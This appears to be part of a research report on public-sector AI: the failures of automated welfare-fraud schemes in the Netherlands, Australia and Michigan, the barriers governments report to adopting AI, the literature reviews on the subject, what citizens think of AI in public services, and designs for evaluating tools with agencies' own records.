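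The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could collect from wages and tax refunds. Until August 2015 it issued these findings without an employee deciding the case. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the findings and found that 93% were wrong, meaning that more than 20,000 claimants had been falsely accused.

The problem was the removal of human checks, combined with rules that treated people who did not reply as guilty. A mismatch can arise because an employer made a typing error or a claimant misread a question, and a phone call might have settled it. But human involvement was not enough to prevent errors, since the state overturned about 44% of the findings in which staff had played some part.

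Michigan refunded about $21 million and agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a class action. In Colorado's trial, by contrast, the software only drafted questions, and an adjudicator decided what to send.

### Which causes would remain today

All three governments ended these practices years ago, so the cases may be a poor guide to current AI, which can read a payslip, ask a claimant for a missing date and explain a letter in several languages. The table shows which causes of the three failures these abilities might remove.

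| Cause | Netherlands | Australia | Michigan | Would a more capable model remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned from officials' past choices | Yes | No | No | No, unless officials also check enough cases at random |
| The system misjudged what people had earned | No | Yes | In part | Often, if it can see pay records week by week |
| People had to prove the agency wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
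| A small mistake or a missed message led to a huge bill | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No official judged the case before the demand went out | No | Mostly | Yes | No |

Better AI would help most in Australia, where the main fault was a crude calculation. But the government already had a better method, asking employers for fortnightly pay, and gave it up to save effort. AI that reduced the work of reading payslips would weaken the reason for giving it up.

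Bias learned from biased records is harder to correct in a stronger model, because the model learns the patterns in those records more faithfully. It would also be better at inferring a person's nationality from other details, as the Dutch model could from the citizen service number, so deleting the nationality field would achieve less. In Amsterdam's pilot, the most recent of these cases, the city found bias after correcting for it.

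The other causes lie in laws, budgets and procedures. Changing the model can't add a hardship clause to a statute or settle who has to prove a debt. The Dutch committee of 2024 warned that the scandal "could happen again tomorrow" because the patterns behind it were still in place.

Current AI could also remove a limit that used to protect people from unnecessary checks. The Dutch agency could check only as many claims each month as its staff had time for. In the earlier example, the model flagged 5,750 claims, of which 4,950 were honest. An office with staff for 500 checks could investigate at most 500 of those claims, while an AI agent that requests documents and assesses the replies could write to all 5,750 claimants.

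Using an AI agent to check claims might be an improvement for honest claimants if the agent cleared them in minutes and the agency kept paying them in the meantime. Dutch families waited a month or more for an official to reach their file. But if the agency stopped payments while the agent waited for a reply, and counted a missed message against the claimant, it would repeat Michigan's mistake on a larger scale.

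## What public bodies say stands in the way

Many government AI projects stop long before they reach the scale of the Dutch or Australian schemes. When auditors, parliamentary committees and researchers have asked why, officials in different countries have given much the same reasons: poor data, old computer systems, a shortage of skilled staff, unclear law, slow purchasing and a lack of money after the pilot.

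### Who answered the surveys

*Use of artificial intelligence in government* (National Audit Office, 2024) reports the most detailed UK survey, which 87 departments and other central government bodies answered in autumn 2023. Only 37% had deployed AI, typically in one or two places each, and 21% had an AI strategy.

By 2026, all 30 UK government departments used AI, up from 81% a year earlier, according to a survey reported in Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI*. The survey also found that 63% had a strategy, up from 35%. These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2023, because the earlier survey included many smaller bodies and left out AI built into other software. The newer survey is a rough guide, because it reached the trade press with comments from a public relations firm.

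In the US, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress. In 2025 GAO reported what officials at 12 agencies found difficult about generative AI.

| Difficulty | Agencies reporting it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Federal rules that don't fit generative AI or obstruct it | 10 |
| Too little computing power or other technical resources | 8 |
| Too little funding | 7 |
| Trouble hiring or training people with the right skills | 6 |
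| Trouble keeping the rules for staff up to date | 6 |
| Biased or false output | 5 |
| Security rules that may prevent some research | 5 |
| Delays in approving commercial products | 3 |

A year later, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined how agencies buy AI. The auditors studied 13 purchases at four agencies, read 44 contracts and agreements, and interviewed officials at five agencies.

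The broadest international source is the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study of 200 government uses of AI. Its chapter *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* lists difficulties that nearly every area of government shares: skills, data, a lack of practical guidance, fear of risk and trouble proving results. Costs, old computer systems and unsuitable laws matter more in some areas than others.

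### Pilots that go no further

Of nearly 1,500 AI uses listed in the EU's public sector, 58% are still in planning, piloting or development. At the US agencies that GAO studied, 159 of 282 generative AI uses in 2024 had not got past development. A database for Latin America and the Caribbean has a higher share in use, 70%, but researchers built it from public information, and governments seldom publicise pilots that they don't take further. The recorded share of projects not yet in use therefore depends a good deal on who compiles the list.

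The US Department of Veterans Affairs piloted a tool named SoKat that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. Officials retired it in January 2023 because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. Ending the pilot was sensible, but nobody recorded what the department had learned, although it was buying several other AI tools for suicide prevention. GAO found that none of the four agencies whose purchases it examined required staff to record such lessons. All four agreed to change their policies.

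In the UK, the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in government* (2025), a report by the MPs who examine public spending, found no systematic way of gathering lessons from pilots and few examples of successful use at scale.

Other pilots succeed but end because nobody funds the next stage. The OECD estimates that licences for Australia's six-month Copilot trial cost about US$1.4 million, at $30 a month for each of 7,600 staff. At that price, licences for 100,000 staff would cost $36 million a year. A one-off grant can cover a trial, but a permanent service needs a place in the yearly budget. Tax authorities told the OECD that small pilots are cheap and easy, but that costs can rise steeply when they extend a tool to more staff. Officials on a US Army project to build shared AI infrastructure said that buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the computing it needs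 afterwards.

AI projects need to show their value to get funding. According to UK government figures cited by the OECD, only 8% of AI projects showed measurable benefits and only 16% showed forecast costs. A finance director who sees neither figure has little reason to approve a project. Weak evaluation is therefore a practical obstacle as well as a scientific one, because a pilot that relied on users' guesses about time saved gives the director almost no useful evidence. In 2023, only 15% of OECD countries had a framework for investing in AI.

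In a survey of UK officials by SAS, which sells analytics software, 67% named cost and budget limits as a difficulty and 63% named a lack of skills. SAS has a commercial interest in the subject, but the ranking is plausible because UK departments are under pressure to cut spending.

Public bodies can scale AI tools. The Ministry of Justice, for example, built its own probation transcription tool and gave it to the whole service in about two months. Much of the recent spread of AI has also needed no pilot, because it came with software that officials already had. Yvonne Gallagher of the National Audit Office describes AI as becoming part of normal business while many organisations still struggle with outdated systems (*AI only works well if the foundations are strong*, 2026).

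### Data that a tool can't reach

Predictive models and chatbots work badly when the records they depend on are on paper, full of typing errors or in another agency's system. Governments hold enormous amounts of data, but the OECD found that they often have difficulty sharing it. Staff may not know whether the rules allow sharing, or may wait months for approval. In contracts with companies, some agencies have signed away the right to reuse their own data. Only 59% of OECD countries have a data strategy for the public sector.

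The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not share the results of a tool that assesses storm damage from aerial photographs with the state and federal partners who help with recovery, because it had not obtained certain data rights when it signed the contract. The tool also had difficulty distinguishing between kinds of dwelling, and officials expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. An agency can pay people to label more photographs, but it may have to renegotiate a contract to get the missing data rights.

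Security rules also limit how staff can use AI tools. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, let staff use commercial generative AI only with public information. This protects people's records, but it means an official can use a chatbot to explain a benefit rule and not to check a claimant's file against it, which is most of the work.

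### Old computer systems

A legacy system is out-of-date software or hardware, often no longer supported by its maker. Computer Weekly's *Public Accounts Committee calls out legacy IT* reports an estimate that 28% of the UK government's systems are legacy systems. Many cannot exchange data with newer software, so even if AI could read an application in seconds, a caseworker might still have to retype the result, as already happens with Pension Credit.

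Replacing legacy IT systems is slow and expensive. In March 2025, 21 of the 72 systems that the government considered highest-risk had no funding for repairs, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *UK plans for AI-powered civil service risk collapse under outdated tech*. The Public Accounts Committee asked the government to work out what legacy systems cost and to track the money for repairing them. Both were due in January 2026, but in May the science department's top official postponed them to the autumn, according to *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of the official's letter to the committee.

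The department also told the committee that it could not produce a ranked list of legacy systems across government. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) explains that the 2024 data were incomplete and out of date, and that a system's severity rating was a poor guide to how much inefficiency it caused. A payroll system may be a serious security risk and still run smoothly, while a safer system may make thousands of caseworkers type everything twice. A government that wants AI to save time would fix the caseworkers' system sooner, but the ratings would give priority to the payroll system.

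The Public Accounts Committee puts losses from fraud and error at £55 billion to £81 billion a year, mostly in tax and welfare. It blames outdated technology and weak leadership for the slow use of data analysis to reduce these losses (Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* covers its report). Better analysis would recover only part of that sum.

### Too few people who understand the tools

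Of the 87 UK bodies in the 2023 survey, 70% said that difficulty recruiting or keeping staff with AI skills held them back. In October 2025 the Public Accounts Committee still described adoption as uneven because expertise was patchy, according to Global Government Forum's *Skills gaps harming public sector AI adoption, warns UK spending watchdog* (2025).

The shortage of technical experts harms projects at every stage. When the US veterans' department was buying a system to help with benefit claims, officials struggled to write criteria for choosing a supplier because they had too few experts. An agency in that position can't easily judge the quality of bids. It also needs experts after the purchase to notice when the tool's accuracy drops. Contractors can fill the gap, but they can cost three to four times as much per person as government staff.

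Staff shortages also weaken oversight of AI. Citing a GAO audit, Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said in October 2026 that staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a person checking AI's work.

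Governments often hope that AI will make up for lost staff, but where the law or common sense requires a person to review each decision, staff cuts can remove the people who make the tool safe to use. Suppose AI drafts 2,000 letters a day for an office and a careful check takes three minutes. The checks take 100 hours of work a day, which requires about 13 full-time staff. If cuts leave eight, they have less than two minutes for each letter.

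In *Effective government workforce planning is key* (July 2026), the National Audit Office asks departments to plan for how AI will change the number, roles and skills of the staff they need. The public sector employs 6.2 million people at a cost of £260 billion a year, so even a small planning error is expensive.

### Unclear law and unclear responsibility

Legal risk was the third most pressing barrier in the 2023 UK survey, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Legal risks are keeping Government bodies from embracing AI, survey shows*. Often no law forbids or even addresses a particular use of AI. The OECD found procurement officials who were unsure whether they could use AI to assess bids and feared that a losing bidder would challenge the result. Officials gain little from a faster process and could have to defend it in court, so not using AI is safer for them.

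Governments also become more cautious when they apply the same heavy checks to every project. A tool that corrects grammar in internal memos needs less scrutiny than a fraud-detection model. Deloitte reviewed an OECD database of AI policies and found that only 2% matched the rules to the level of risk.

Still, some of the barriers that surveys count protect the public. Ten US agencies found it hard to reconcile generative AI with certain rules, including those on privacy and cybersecurity. In the UK in 2023, only 15 of the 32 bodies already using AI said they always or usually identified a use at organisational level before deploying it, which suggests that some had too little control. The Dutch benefits agency would have done less damage if someone had stopped its model until lawyers had examined the nationality indicator.

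### Buying AI and depending on sellers

Leaders at the US veterans' department told GAO that a standard federal contract can take two years to award, by which time the product is out of date. Using an existing contract is quicker but gives an agency less say over the terms. FEMA used an existing contract for a tool that helped communities write disaster plans, and then could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award. FEMA had retired the tool by February 2026.

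Vague requirements can make it hard to hold suppliers to account. Maven, a Pentagon programme that finds possible targets in satellite and aerial images, began without well-defined requirements because the department wanted results fast. Officials then found they could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables, and they wrote performance measures into later contracts.

Prices are hard to judge as well. One company asked the US Army for about $300,000 per vehicle per year to license targeting software, which would have come to more than $500 million a year. The Army refused. For its government-wide chatbot service, the General Services Administration chose to pay by use instead of buying a licence for each person, because it expected most employees to use the service lightly. In the UK trials, about a fifth of Copilot licence holders had not opened the tool in a month, which suggests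 that paying by use can save a lot.

Public bodies find it difficult to leave a supplier once they have built their work around it. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee named this dependence as one of the barriers to digital government, citing Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the data company Palantir, and called the government "worryingly comfortable" with it. The committee also sees reliance on foreign suppliers as a weakness that hostile states could exploit.

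The UK government has a purchasing system for AI with 598 approved suppliers, about 85% of them small or medium-sized firms. These figures don't show which suppliers win contracts.

### Staff who resist and staff who don't wait

Some officials avoid AI after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than they are. Others fear for their jobs. A lack of training makes both problems worse. In a 2024 trade union survey of 2,000 Australian public servants, 92% said they had received no training on AI and only 16% felt equipped to use it. The survey was done before the government introduced a basic course for all staff that October.

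Resistance is only part of the difficulty, because many staff use AI without permission. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026), a study of English-style local government in the UK, reports that one interviewee counted more than a thousand users a month reaching ChatGPT from a council's network. Other interviewees described colleagues pasting case notes into public chatbots, which national guidance forbids. An official survey could record such a council as slow to adopt AI when its real difficulty is that it can't see or control how its staff already use it.

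### Is training the main barrier?

Gomes (2026), in *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, argues that the main obstacle is a lack of training. Two government units in Brazil's Federal District had access to free chatbots, but staff in the first were not using them to speed up their work. Gomes designed a 20-hour course on how language models work, how to write instructions for them, which tasks suit them, and how to protect personal data. Staff then used free versions of commercial chatbots loaded with the relevant laws, removed names and case numbers before asking anything, and had people review every draft.

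One unit handles disciplinary cases for the health department. The other checks contracts and spending for the economic development department.

| | Health unit, 2023 to 2024 | Economic development unit, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 17.9 to 14.7 days (down 18%) | 34 to 17 days (down 50%) |
| Cases processed | 1,752 to 1,581 (down 10%) | 256 to 336 (up 31%) |
| Technical reports issued | – | 66 to 122 (up 85%) |

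The figures come from the government's own case system, which is better evidence than staff estimates of how much faster they work. But there was no comparison unit, and several other explanations fit the figures.

The health unit handled 171 fewer cases in 2024. The system measures the whole time a case spends in the unit, including waiting, so a lighter load would shorten that time without any AI. Gomes calculates that the unit gained capacity for 352 more cases, but it did not process more. The time for one type of case fell from 17.8 days to less than one, which is probably too large a drop for faster drafting to explain. The school of government did not approve the course until 22 July 2024, more than halfway through the "AI year".

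The gains in the economic development unit are larger and harder to dismiss, since output rose while times fell. But the 85% increase in technical reports is measured against 2024, which was a weak year. Compared with 2023, when the unit issued about 82 reports, the increase is about 50%.

Gomes invented the method, taught the course, managed both units and signed the official report on the first unit. The paper discloses this and acknowledges that new leadership and reorganised workflows arrived at the same time as the training. It argues that gains in two very different units are hard to attribute to chance. That is fair, but the same new manager came to both units, which could also explain the gains.

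A researcher could run a better test by comparing units whose staff took the course early with those whose staff took it later. The course is open to staff across the Federal District, and the District's case system records processing times by unit.

### Or do the routines have to change?

The rival explanation is that AI tools help only when an organisation changes its routines, structure, governance and culture. Xavier (2026) makes this case in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, drawing on earlier research that includes a 2025 paper by Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and Janssen.

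In the economic development unit, for example, three people review each document: the person who drafts it, a supervisor and the official who signs. If the supervisor reads the queue only on Fridays, changing that schedule will get documents out sooner, but training the drafter won't.

Gomes's results fit this explanation about as well as the training explanation, because the workflows changed at the same time. The National Audit Office also concluded in 2024 that large benefits would probably require new processes and a different workforce.

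However, Xavier's article is a synthesis with no new data, and the claim is hard to disprove because someone can nearly always find a routine that changed when a tool helped or one that stayed the same when it failed. A 2024 study that Xavier cites compares agencies that keep AI specialists in a separate team with agencies that spread them among other staff. Both arrangements had difficulties, so a manager can't use the theory to choose between them.

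Separating the two explanations would require a trial in which four groups of similar offices use the same tool. One group would get training, one a redesigned workflow, one both and one neither. Until someone runs such a trial, the safest assumption is that training and workflow both matter but don't explain every difficulty. For example, neither training nor a redesigned workflow would have given FEMA the data rights missing from its contract.

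### National plans and local councils

The UK government writes most AI policy, but councils deliver most public services. To study how national policy is put into practice locally, Lyu and colleagues interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and charity staff between June and August 2025. They paid particular attention to support for children with special educational needs and disabilities, where the law requires a plan for each child.

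National documents set out principles of fairness, transparency and accountability. Interviewees said these rarely helped them decide everyday questions, such as whether they could put a child's assessment into an approved tool. One said their council's policy was full of jargon and kept where nobody would find it. About 2% of staff in local public services have a digital or data background, compared with 6% across the public sector, so few councils have people who can turn the principles into specific rules.

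If a council takes a year to approve a safe tool, staff under pressure may use an unsafe one in the meantime, which is the risk the delay was meant to avoid. Several interviewees thought doing nothing was the greater danger.

Responsibility is also unclear. The people formally accountable for a tool often lack the authority or knowledge to change it, and councils depend on suppliers who may be slow to act on complaints. One interviewee recalled a social worker who asked Copilot to summarise an assessment and got something completely different. Had the social worker not noticed, the person being assessed might have received the wrong care plan. Parents worry that children's plans will all start to look alike.

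One participant said that councils working with universities were moving faster. That may be true, but well-staffed councils are also more likely to find a university partner. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks and other interviewees, so the study shows which problems exist and how they connect, but not how many councils have them.

### Poorer countries

There is less evidence from poorer countries. Kampira and Mukonza (2025), in *E-Government/AI Integration State and Capacity in Developing Countries*, reviewed 50 studies from 20 countries and concluded that the benefits of adding AI to online public services were still mostly potential. Many of these governments are adding AI to incomplete online services, so missing digital records are a more common problem for them than old ones. They also have to fund basic infrastructure and write data protection rules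 while they experiment.

The review was meant to cover low-income countries, but all 50 studies come from middle-income ones, including 24 from India and China. Its conclusions may therefore be too optimistic for the poorest states. But shortages don't always block a project. Togo used phone records because it had no good register of household incomes, and the Brazilian units used free software because they had no budget for anything else.

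### What officials can't see from their desks

Surveys about barriers record only what managers notice and are willing to report. Managers find it easier to tell an auditor that money is short than that their leadership has no plan. In the UK, public bodies answering the 2023 survey cited skills and legal risk as barriers, and the MPs who questioned them added weak leadership to the list. Managers may also be unaware of staff who paste case notes into ChatGPT.

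The difficulties that public bodies report also change with experience. Most bodies in the 2023 survey had not yet deployed AI, so they were partly predicting what would be hard. The US officials whom GAO interviewed from 2024 to 2026 had bought AI, and they talked about data rights, testing after the contract award and running costs. Some of the difference arises because GAO asked about purchasing, but bodies that have never signed an AI contract are also unlikely to report problems with contract terms.

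Trends in reported barriers can be misleading when more public bodies start using AI. Suppose that 60 of 100 bodies have never used AI, and 45 of those 60 name skills as a barrier, compared with 16 of the 40 that have used it. Overall, 61% name skills. If the number that have used AI later rises to 80 and the proportion naming skills stays the same within each group, the overall figure falls to 47%.

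The number of bodies naming a barrier also does not show how much damage it does. A common barrier, such as a shortage of training, may slow many projects slightly, while a rarer one, such as lacking the right to use data, may end a project. GAO kept only the challenges that most of its five agencies had raised and then confirmed them with all five, so an obstacle that ruined a single project would not appear among its six main challenges.

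Researchers would learn more by following projects over time than by asking about them once. For example, the OECD presents FEMA's damage-assessment tool as a success with measured results, because after Hurricane Ian in 2022 it cut the number of buildings needing human review from over a million to 77,000. But by February 2026, officials told GAO, FEMA had stopped using what appears to be the same tool. When the OECD tried to revisit government projects it had described earlier, it found few updates.

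## What literature reviews find and the research they call for

Several teams have systematically reviewed the literature on AI in government since 2020. Such reviews aim to cover a whole subject, and the reviewers list the databases they searched, the search terms they used and the papers they kept so that others can repeat the search. These reviews are a good guide to what scholars have written but a much poorer guide to the effects of AI, because few of the papers reviewed measured those effects.

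### What the reviewers searched and kept

Zuiderwijk, Chen and Salem reviewed papers on how AI changes public policy and services in *Implications of the use of artificial intelligence in public governance* (2021). *AI adoption and diffusion in public administration* (Madan and Ashok, 2023) covers why public bodies adopt AI and what conflicts follow. *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Government Functions* covers articles from 2012 to 2023 in journals ranked by a British association of business schools. For *AI in Digital Government*, Khisro reviewed recent articles from two leading journals. For *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2025), Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues listed the data problems that hinder governments' adoption of AI and asked 21 experts to correct the list. Kampira and Mukonza reviewed research on developing countries.

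| Review | Papers found | Papers kept | What the kept papers were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuiderwijk and colleagues | 85 | 26 | 21 qualitative, 2 quantitative, 3 mixed |
| Madan and Ashok | 166 | 73 | 42 conceptual papers or literature reviews, 21 qualitative, 7 quantitative, 3 mixed |
| *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Government Functions* | 2,870 | 61 | 21 qualitative, 17 quantitative, 6 mixed, 12 reviews, 5 conceptual |
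| Khisro | 60 | 22 | Open-access articles from 2019 to 2023 |
| Nikiforova and colleagues | 213 | 43 | Papers on data problems, many probably conceptual |
| Kampira and Mukonza | 1,431 | 50 | 33 qualitative, 17 quantitative |

The results of the two largest searches include duplicates. The numbers also depend heavily on the filters. From the longest list of 2,870 papers, the reviewers dropped 2,404 (84%) because their journals were not on the ranked list, and later another 85 because they dealt only with technical matters.

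Zuiderwijk's team treat the small number of studies they ended up with as a sign of how little research exists. That is partly right, but they also took only the first 30 results from one of their databases and limited two of their searches to fields such as public administration and political science, leaving out computer science and economics. Economists ran the field trials at Senegal's tax authority and the US child-protection agency, so a search with the same filters today would probably miss those trials.

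The reviews also overlap. Sixteen of the 26 papers that Zuiderwijk and colleagues included relied on literature reviews, and Khisro's 22 articles include the reviews by Zuiderwijk's team and by Madan and Ashok. A claim can therefore pass from one review to the next and look better supported each time. For example, *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Government Functions* credits AI with cost savings and shorter waiting times, but its only source for that sentence is an earlier review, which it elsewhere calls conceptual.

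### Benefits and challenges on the lists

The reviewers mostly agree on what belongs on the lists, and they acknowledge that the evidence for the benefits is weak. Zuiderwijk and colleagues list "potential" benefits, and the review of ranked journals lists "claimed" ones. Kampira and Mukonza found that some authors reported real gains in India and China, but more described the benefits as promising or still to come.

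The table combines the main entries. The last two columns use trials, audits and inquiries outside the reviews to show which entries are now supported by a measured outcome.

| Entry | Has anyone measured it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits** | | |
| Faster work | Yes, for some tasks | Irish central bank staff answered questions on long reports in 33 minutes with AI and 50 without |
| Lower spending | Not convincingly | UK departments do not report how much of their savings came from AI |
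| Better decisions | Yes, with mixed results | Child injuries fell in the US child-protection trial, but Colorado's adjudicators did no better with AI |
| Better detection of fraud and risk | Mostly calculated from old records | In Senegal's field trial, inspectors chose better audits than a formula did |
| Satisfied users | Yes, in surveys | 64% of 45 people surveyed in the GOV.UK app pilot |
| Economic growth, a cleaner environment | No | – |
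| **Challenges** | | |
| Poor or inaccessible data | Documented, but rarely costed | The US disaster agency lacked the rights to share a tool's results |
| Too few skilled staff | Only as officials' opinions | 70% of UK bodies surveyed in 2023 |
| Bias against some groups | Yes | Amsterdam's pilot of a welfare-fraud model |
| Wrong decisions that nobody answers for | Yes | 93% of the automated fraud findings that Michigan reviewed were wrong |
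| Job losses | Not in the reviews | – |
| Energy use | Not in the reviews | – |

There is better evidence of harms than of benefits, partly because courts, parliaments and journalists forced agencies to disclose harms, while no one compels agencies to prove that a tool helped. Some challenges were also added to the lists late. For example, the list that Nikiforova and colleagues drew from 43 papers did not include environmental harm until the experts they consulted added it.

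A list can also put a case under the wrong heading. *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Government Functions* cites Australia's Robodebt scheme as evidence that restrictive government policies hold AI back, but the problem with Robodebt was that it had too few restrictions.

Madan and Ashok's treatment is more useful because they pair benefits with the harms that come with them. They describe five such tensions:

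- **Automation or support.** Replacing an official's judgement saves more money than informing it, but gives up more control.
- **Nudging or autonomy.** Personalised messages can steer people towards a policy goal without their knowledge.
- **Access or privacy.** A model improves with more data, including data that people supplied for another purpose.
- **Accuracy or equal treatment.** Details such as neighbourhood can sharpen a prediction while standing in for race.
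- **Accuracy, openness or resistance to gaming.** The most accurate models can be hard to explain, but a tax authority that publishes exactly what triggers an audit also tells evaders what to avoid.

Some dilemmas are practical, meaning they come from limits of technology or money, while true dilemmas would remain without those limits. An agency that can't explain a score because its supplier keeps the model secret has a practical dilemma, which a better contract could resolve. Amsterdam's conflict between kinds of fairness was partly a true dilemma.

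### Why researchers call the field young

The review of ranked journals traces the first study of AI in public administration to 1989. That study dealt with expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by specialists. But 58 of the 61 papers in the review date from 2019 or later, as do 85% of those in Madan and Ashok's review.

Few of the reviewed papers test their claims. Only 10% of those in Madan and Ashok's review are quantitative, and most of the rest set out concepts or summarise other work. Zuiderwijk and colleagues found that the typical paper was a literature review or a case study. Only four of the 26 papers they reviewed mentioned any theory, and none tested one. Only one made its data public, so other researchers could rarely check the results.

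Quantitative papers make up a larger share of the later reviews, at 28% in the review of ranked journals and 34% in the review of developing countries. The reviewers used different filters, so the figures don't form a trend, though the field might be maturing. A quantitative paper may also only survey officials about whether they like the idea of AI.

Researchers also disagree on what counts as AI. Khisro complains that there is no common definition of AI in digital government. Madan and Ashok restricted their review to machine learning and language processing, while the search of the ranked journals included "automation" and "business analytics". Nine of the papers that Zuiderwijk and colleagues included in their review discussed AI without naming a type. A finding about a chatbot that answers passport questions might therefore be reported as a finding about "AI" and applied to a model that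 selects people for fraud checks. Zuiderwijk and colleagues also found papers with AI in the title that were about something else, which they call a dishonest practice.

Effects on the public get little attention. Madan and Ashok found many papers on efficiency and convenience but few that treated fairness or inclusion as an outcome to plan for. Of 22 articles, Khisro classed 17 as being about improving what governments already do and five as being about new kinds of service.

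China and India have produced a good deal of the research, but very little comes from the poorest states, so the usual complaint that research concentrates on rich countries is only partly true. Most of the reviewers read only papers in English, so they may have missed work in other languages. Nikiforova's experts came mainly from Europe and the Americas.

Zuiderwijk and colleagues find it encouraging that early research on online government, which also lacked theory and rigour, improved over the following decade. Research on government AI may do the same, and it will improve faster if agencies release data on outcomes.

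### What citizens think of AI in public services

Between 2019 and April 2025, researchers published about 30 empirical studies of how people see AI in digital government services. Two thirds were about chatbots. People were more willing to use a service they found useful and easy to use, and trust in both the technology and the government made them more favourable. Privacy was the most common worry, but some people who worried about it would still share personal details if the service seemed useful enough.

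Many people were also wary of AI that makes decisions or handles complicated requests. In an experiment on contacting the government, people were less likely to get in touch if a machine would reply, and least likely if the machine learned from data instead of following fixed rules. Madan and Ashok cite Gesk and Leyer, who found that people preferred a human for services specific to their own case and hesitated to use AI for general services because they feared it would fail.

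Trials of prototypes revealed more practical complaints. When 53 people tested a chatbot for passport applications, 17 had trouble making it understand them and 12 objected to long answers and the lack of human help. Current models understand questions far better, so the first complaint is probably out of date, but the second may still apply.

The evidence on attitudes has two large gaps. First, respondents were mostly aged 18 to 30, fairly well educated and recruited online. Such samples would rarely include a disabled pensioner with no internet connection, to whom the loss of a phone line might matter most. Second, nearly all the studies measured intentions, opinions or satisfaction, and only two examined use of a service.

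Attitudes towards hidden uses of AI are even less clear, because these studies covered services that people can see, such as chatbots and online forms. If a model marks someone's benefit claim for investigation, that person may never learn that a model was involved, and so can't be asked about it.

### The research agenda

Zuiderwijk and colleagues make 15 recommendations. Eight concern how to do the research. They want scholars to study particular kinds of AI in particular places, use more quantitative methods, test claims with evidence from the public sector instead of borrowing from firms, explain results as well as describe them, and share data. The other seven name subjects:

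1. Theory that draws on several disciplines.
2. Plans and measures of progress for national AI strategies.
3. Ways of managing risk.
4. Communication with the public and others affected.
5. Forms of governance beyond voluntary standards.
6. How to measure performance and impact.
7. What happens when governments use AI on a larger scale.

Madan and Ashok organise their questions by stage. Before adoption, they ask which resources, leaders and outside pressures lead an agency to take up AI. During implementation, they ask how agencies buy and manage the tools. Once a tool is in routine use, they ask how each of the five tensions develops, such as who is accountable for a decision based on AI and what happens to groups already at risk. Nikiforova's team call for studies that follow the same obstacles over several years and compare countries.

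Researchers could act on some of these agendas more easily than others. They could study how agencies' data rules affect bias in their models. *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Government Functions* also asks how governments can make sure that AI benefits society and has no negative consequences. No study could answer that question because it doesn't specify a tool, an outcome or a comparison.

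### What later work has answered

Researchers have made the most progress on the experiments with particular tools that Zuiderwijk's team called for. These include the randomised trials in Ireland, Los Angeles and Colorado, which are also the best evidence on the tension between automating a decision and supporting the person who makes it.

Measurement has improved too. In 2021 Zuiderwijk and colleagues reported a lack of standards for judging AI's performance. The UK now has official guidance on impact evaluation, and experts have written questions about food assistance to test chatbots.

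Research on risk has advanced mainly by studying failures. Inquiries into the Dutch and Australian schemes explain in detail what went wrong, but hardly anyone has tested which safeguards would have prevented it. Research on scale has progressed about as far, because the rollout of the probation service's transcription tool produced good usage figures but left no comparison group.

Researchers still have almost no evidence on how people's lives change a year or more after an agency adopts an AI tool, on the full cost of running one, or on how these tools affect public sector jobs. Very few studies still cover low-income countries.

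In their research agendas, neither Zuiderwijk and colleagues nor Madan and Ashok asked what would happen when the public used AI to write to the government. Madan and Ashok came closest when they warned that a new industry might help people manipulate government algorithms.

### Designs for the open questions

Agencies could study many of the remaining questions using their own records. The table gives the outcome, comparison and data for five such studies.

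| Question | Outcome to measure | Comparison | Data the agency would have to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a tool improve the service or only speed up a task? | Days from application to decision, and the share of decisions overturned | Offices that get the tool early and offices that get it later, in random order | Dates and results of cases by office, and the day each office got the tool |
| Do the gains last, and do errors appear later? | Appeals, repeat contacts and wrong payments over at least two years | Similar offices that go without the tool throughout | Records that follow each case for years, and the version of the tool in use |
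| Who bears the errors? | Share of correct claims flagged and of incorrect claims missed, for each group | The same groups under the old method | Scores for every claim, results of random checks, and applicants' characteristics |
| Does the tool pay for itself? | Total cost per correct decision | The same service without AI, and with an ordinary software upgrade | Contracts, staff hours, appeals and compensation |
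| Does openness help people cheat? | Errors that random checks find | Regions where the agency publishes its criteria and regions where it doesn't | Results of random checks before and after publication |

Most agencies can't install a tool everywhere on the same day, so they have to stagger the rollout. If they choose the order at random, the offices still waiting can serve as a control group at little extra cost. Suppose 40 benefit offices take an average of 30 days to decide a claim. Ten randomly chosen offices get the tool in January, and by April they take 24 days. The other 30 take 27 days, because a winter rush has ended. The tool therefore accounts for three of the six days saved in the first ten offices.

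The number of offices matters more than the number of claims, because claims in the same office share a manager and local habits. To correct for this, statisticians divide the number of claims by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of claims studied per office and *ρ* is the share of the variation that comes from differences between offices. With 100 claims from each of 40 offices and a *ρ* of 0.05, the divisor is 5.95, so 4,000 claims give about as much information as 670 unrelated ones. Studying 200 claims per office raises this only to about 730, while doubling the number of offices raises it to about 1,340. Comparing each office with its own past recovers some of the lost precision, but a pilot in two or three offices still can't settle much, however many claims they handle.

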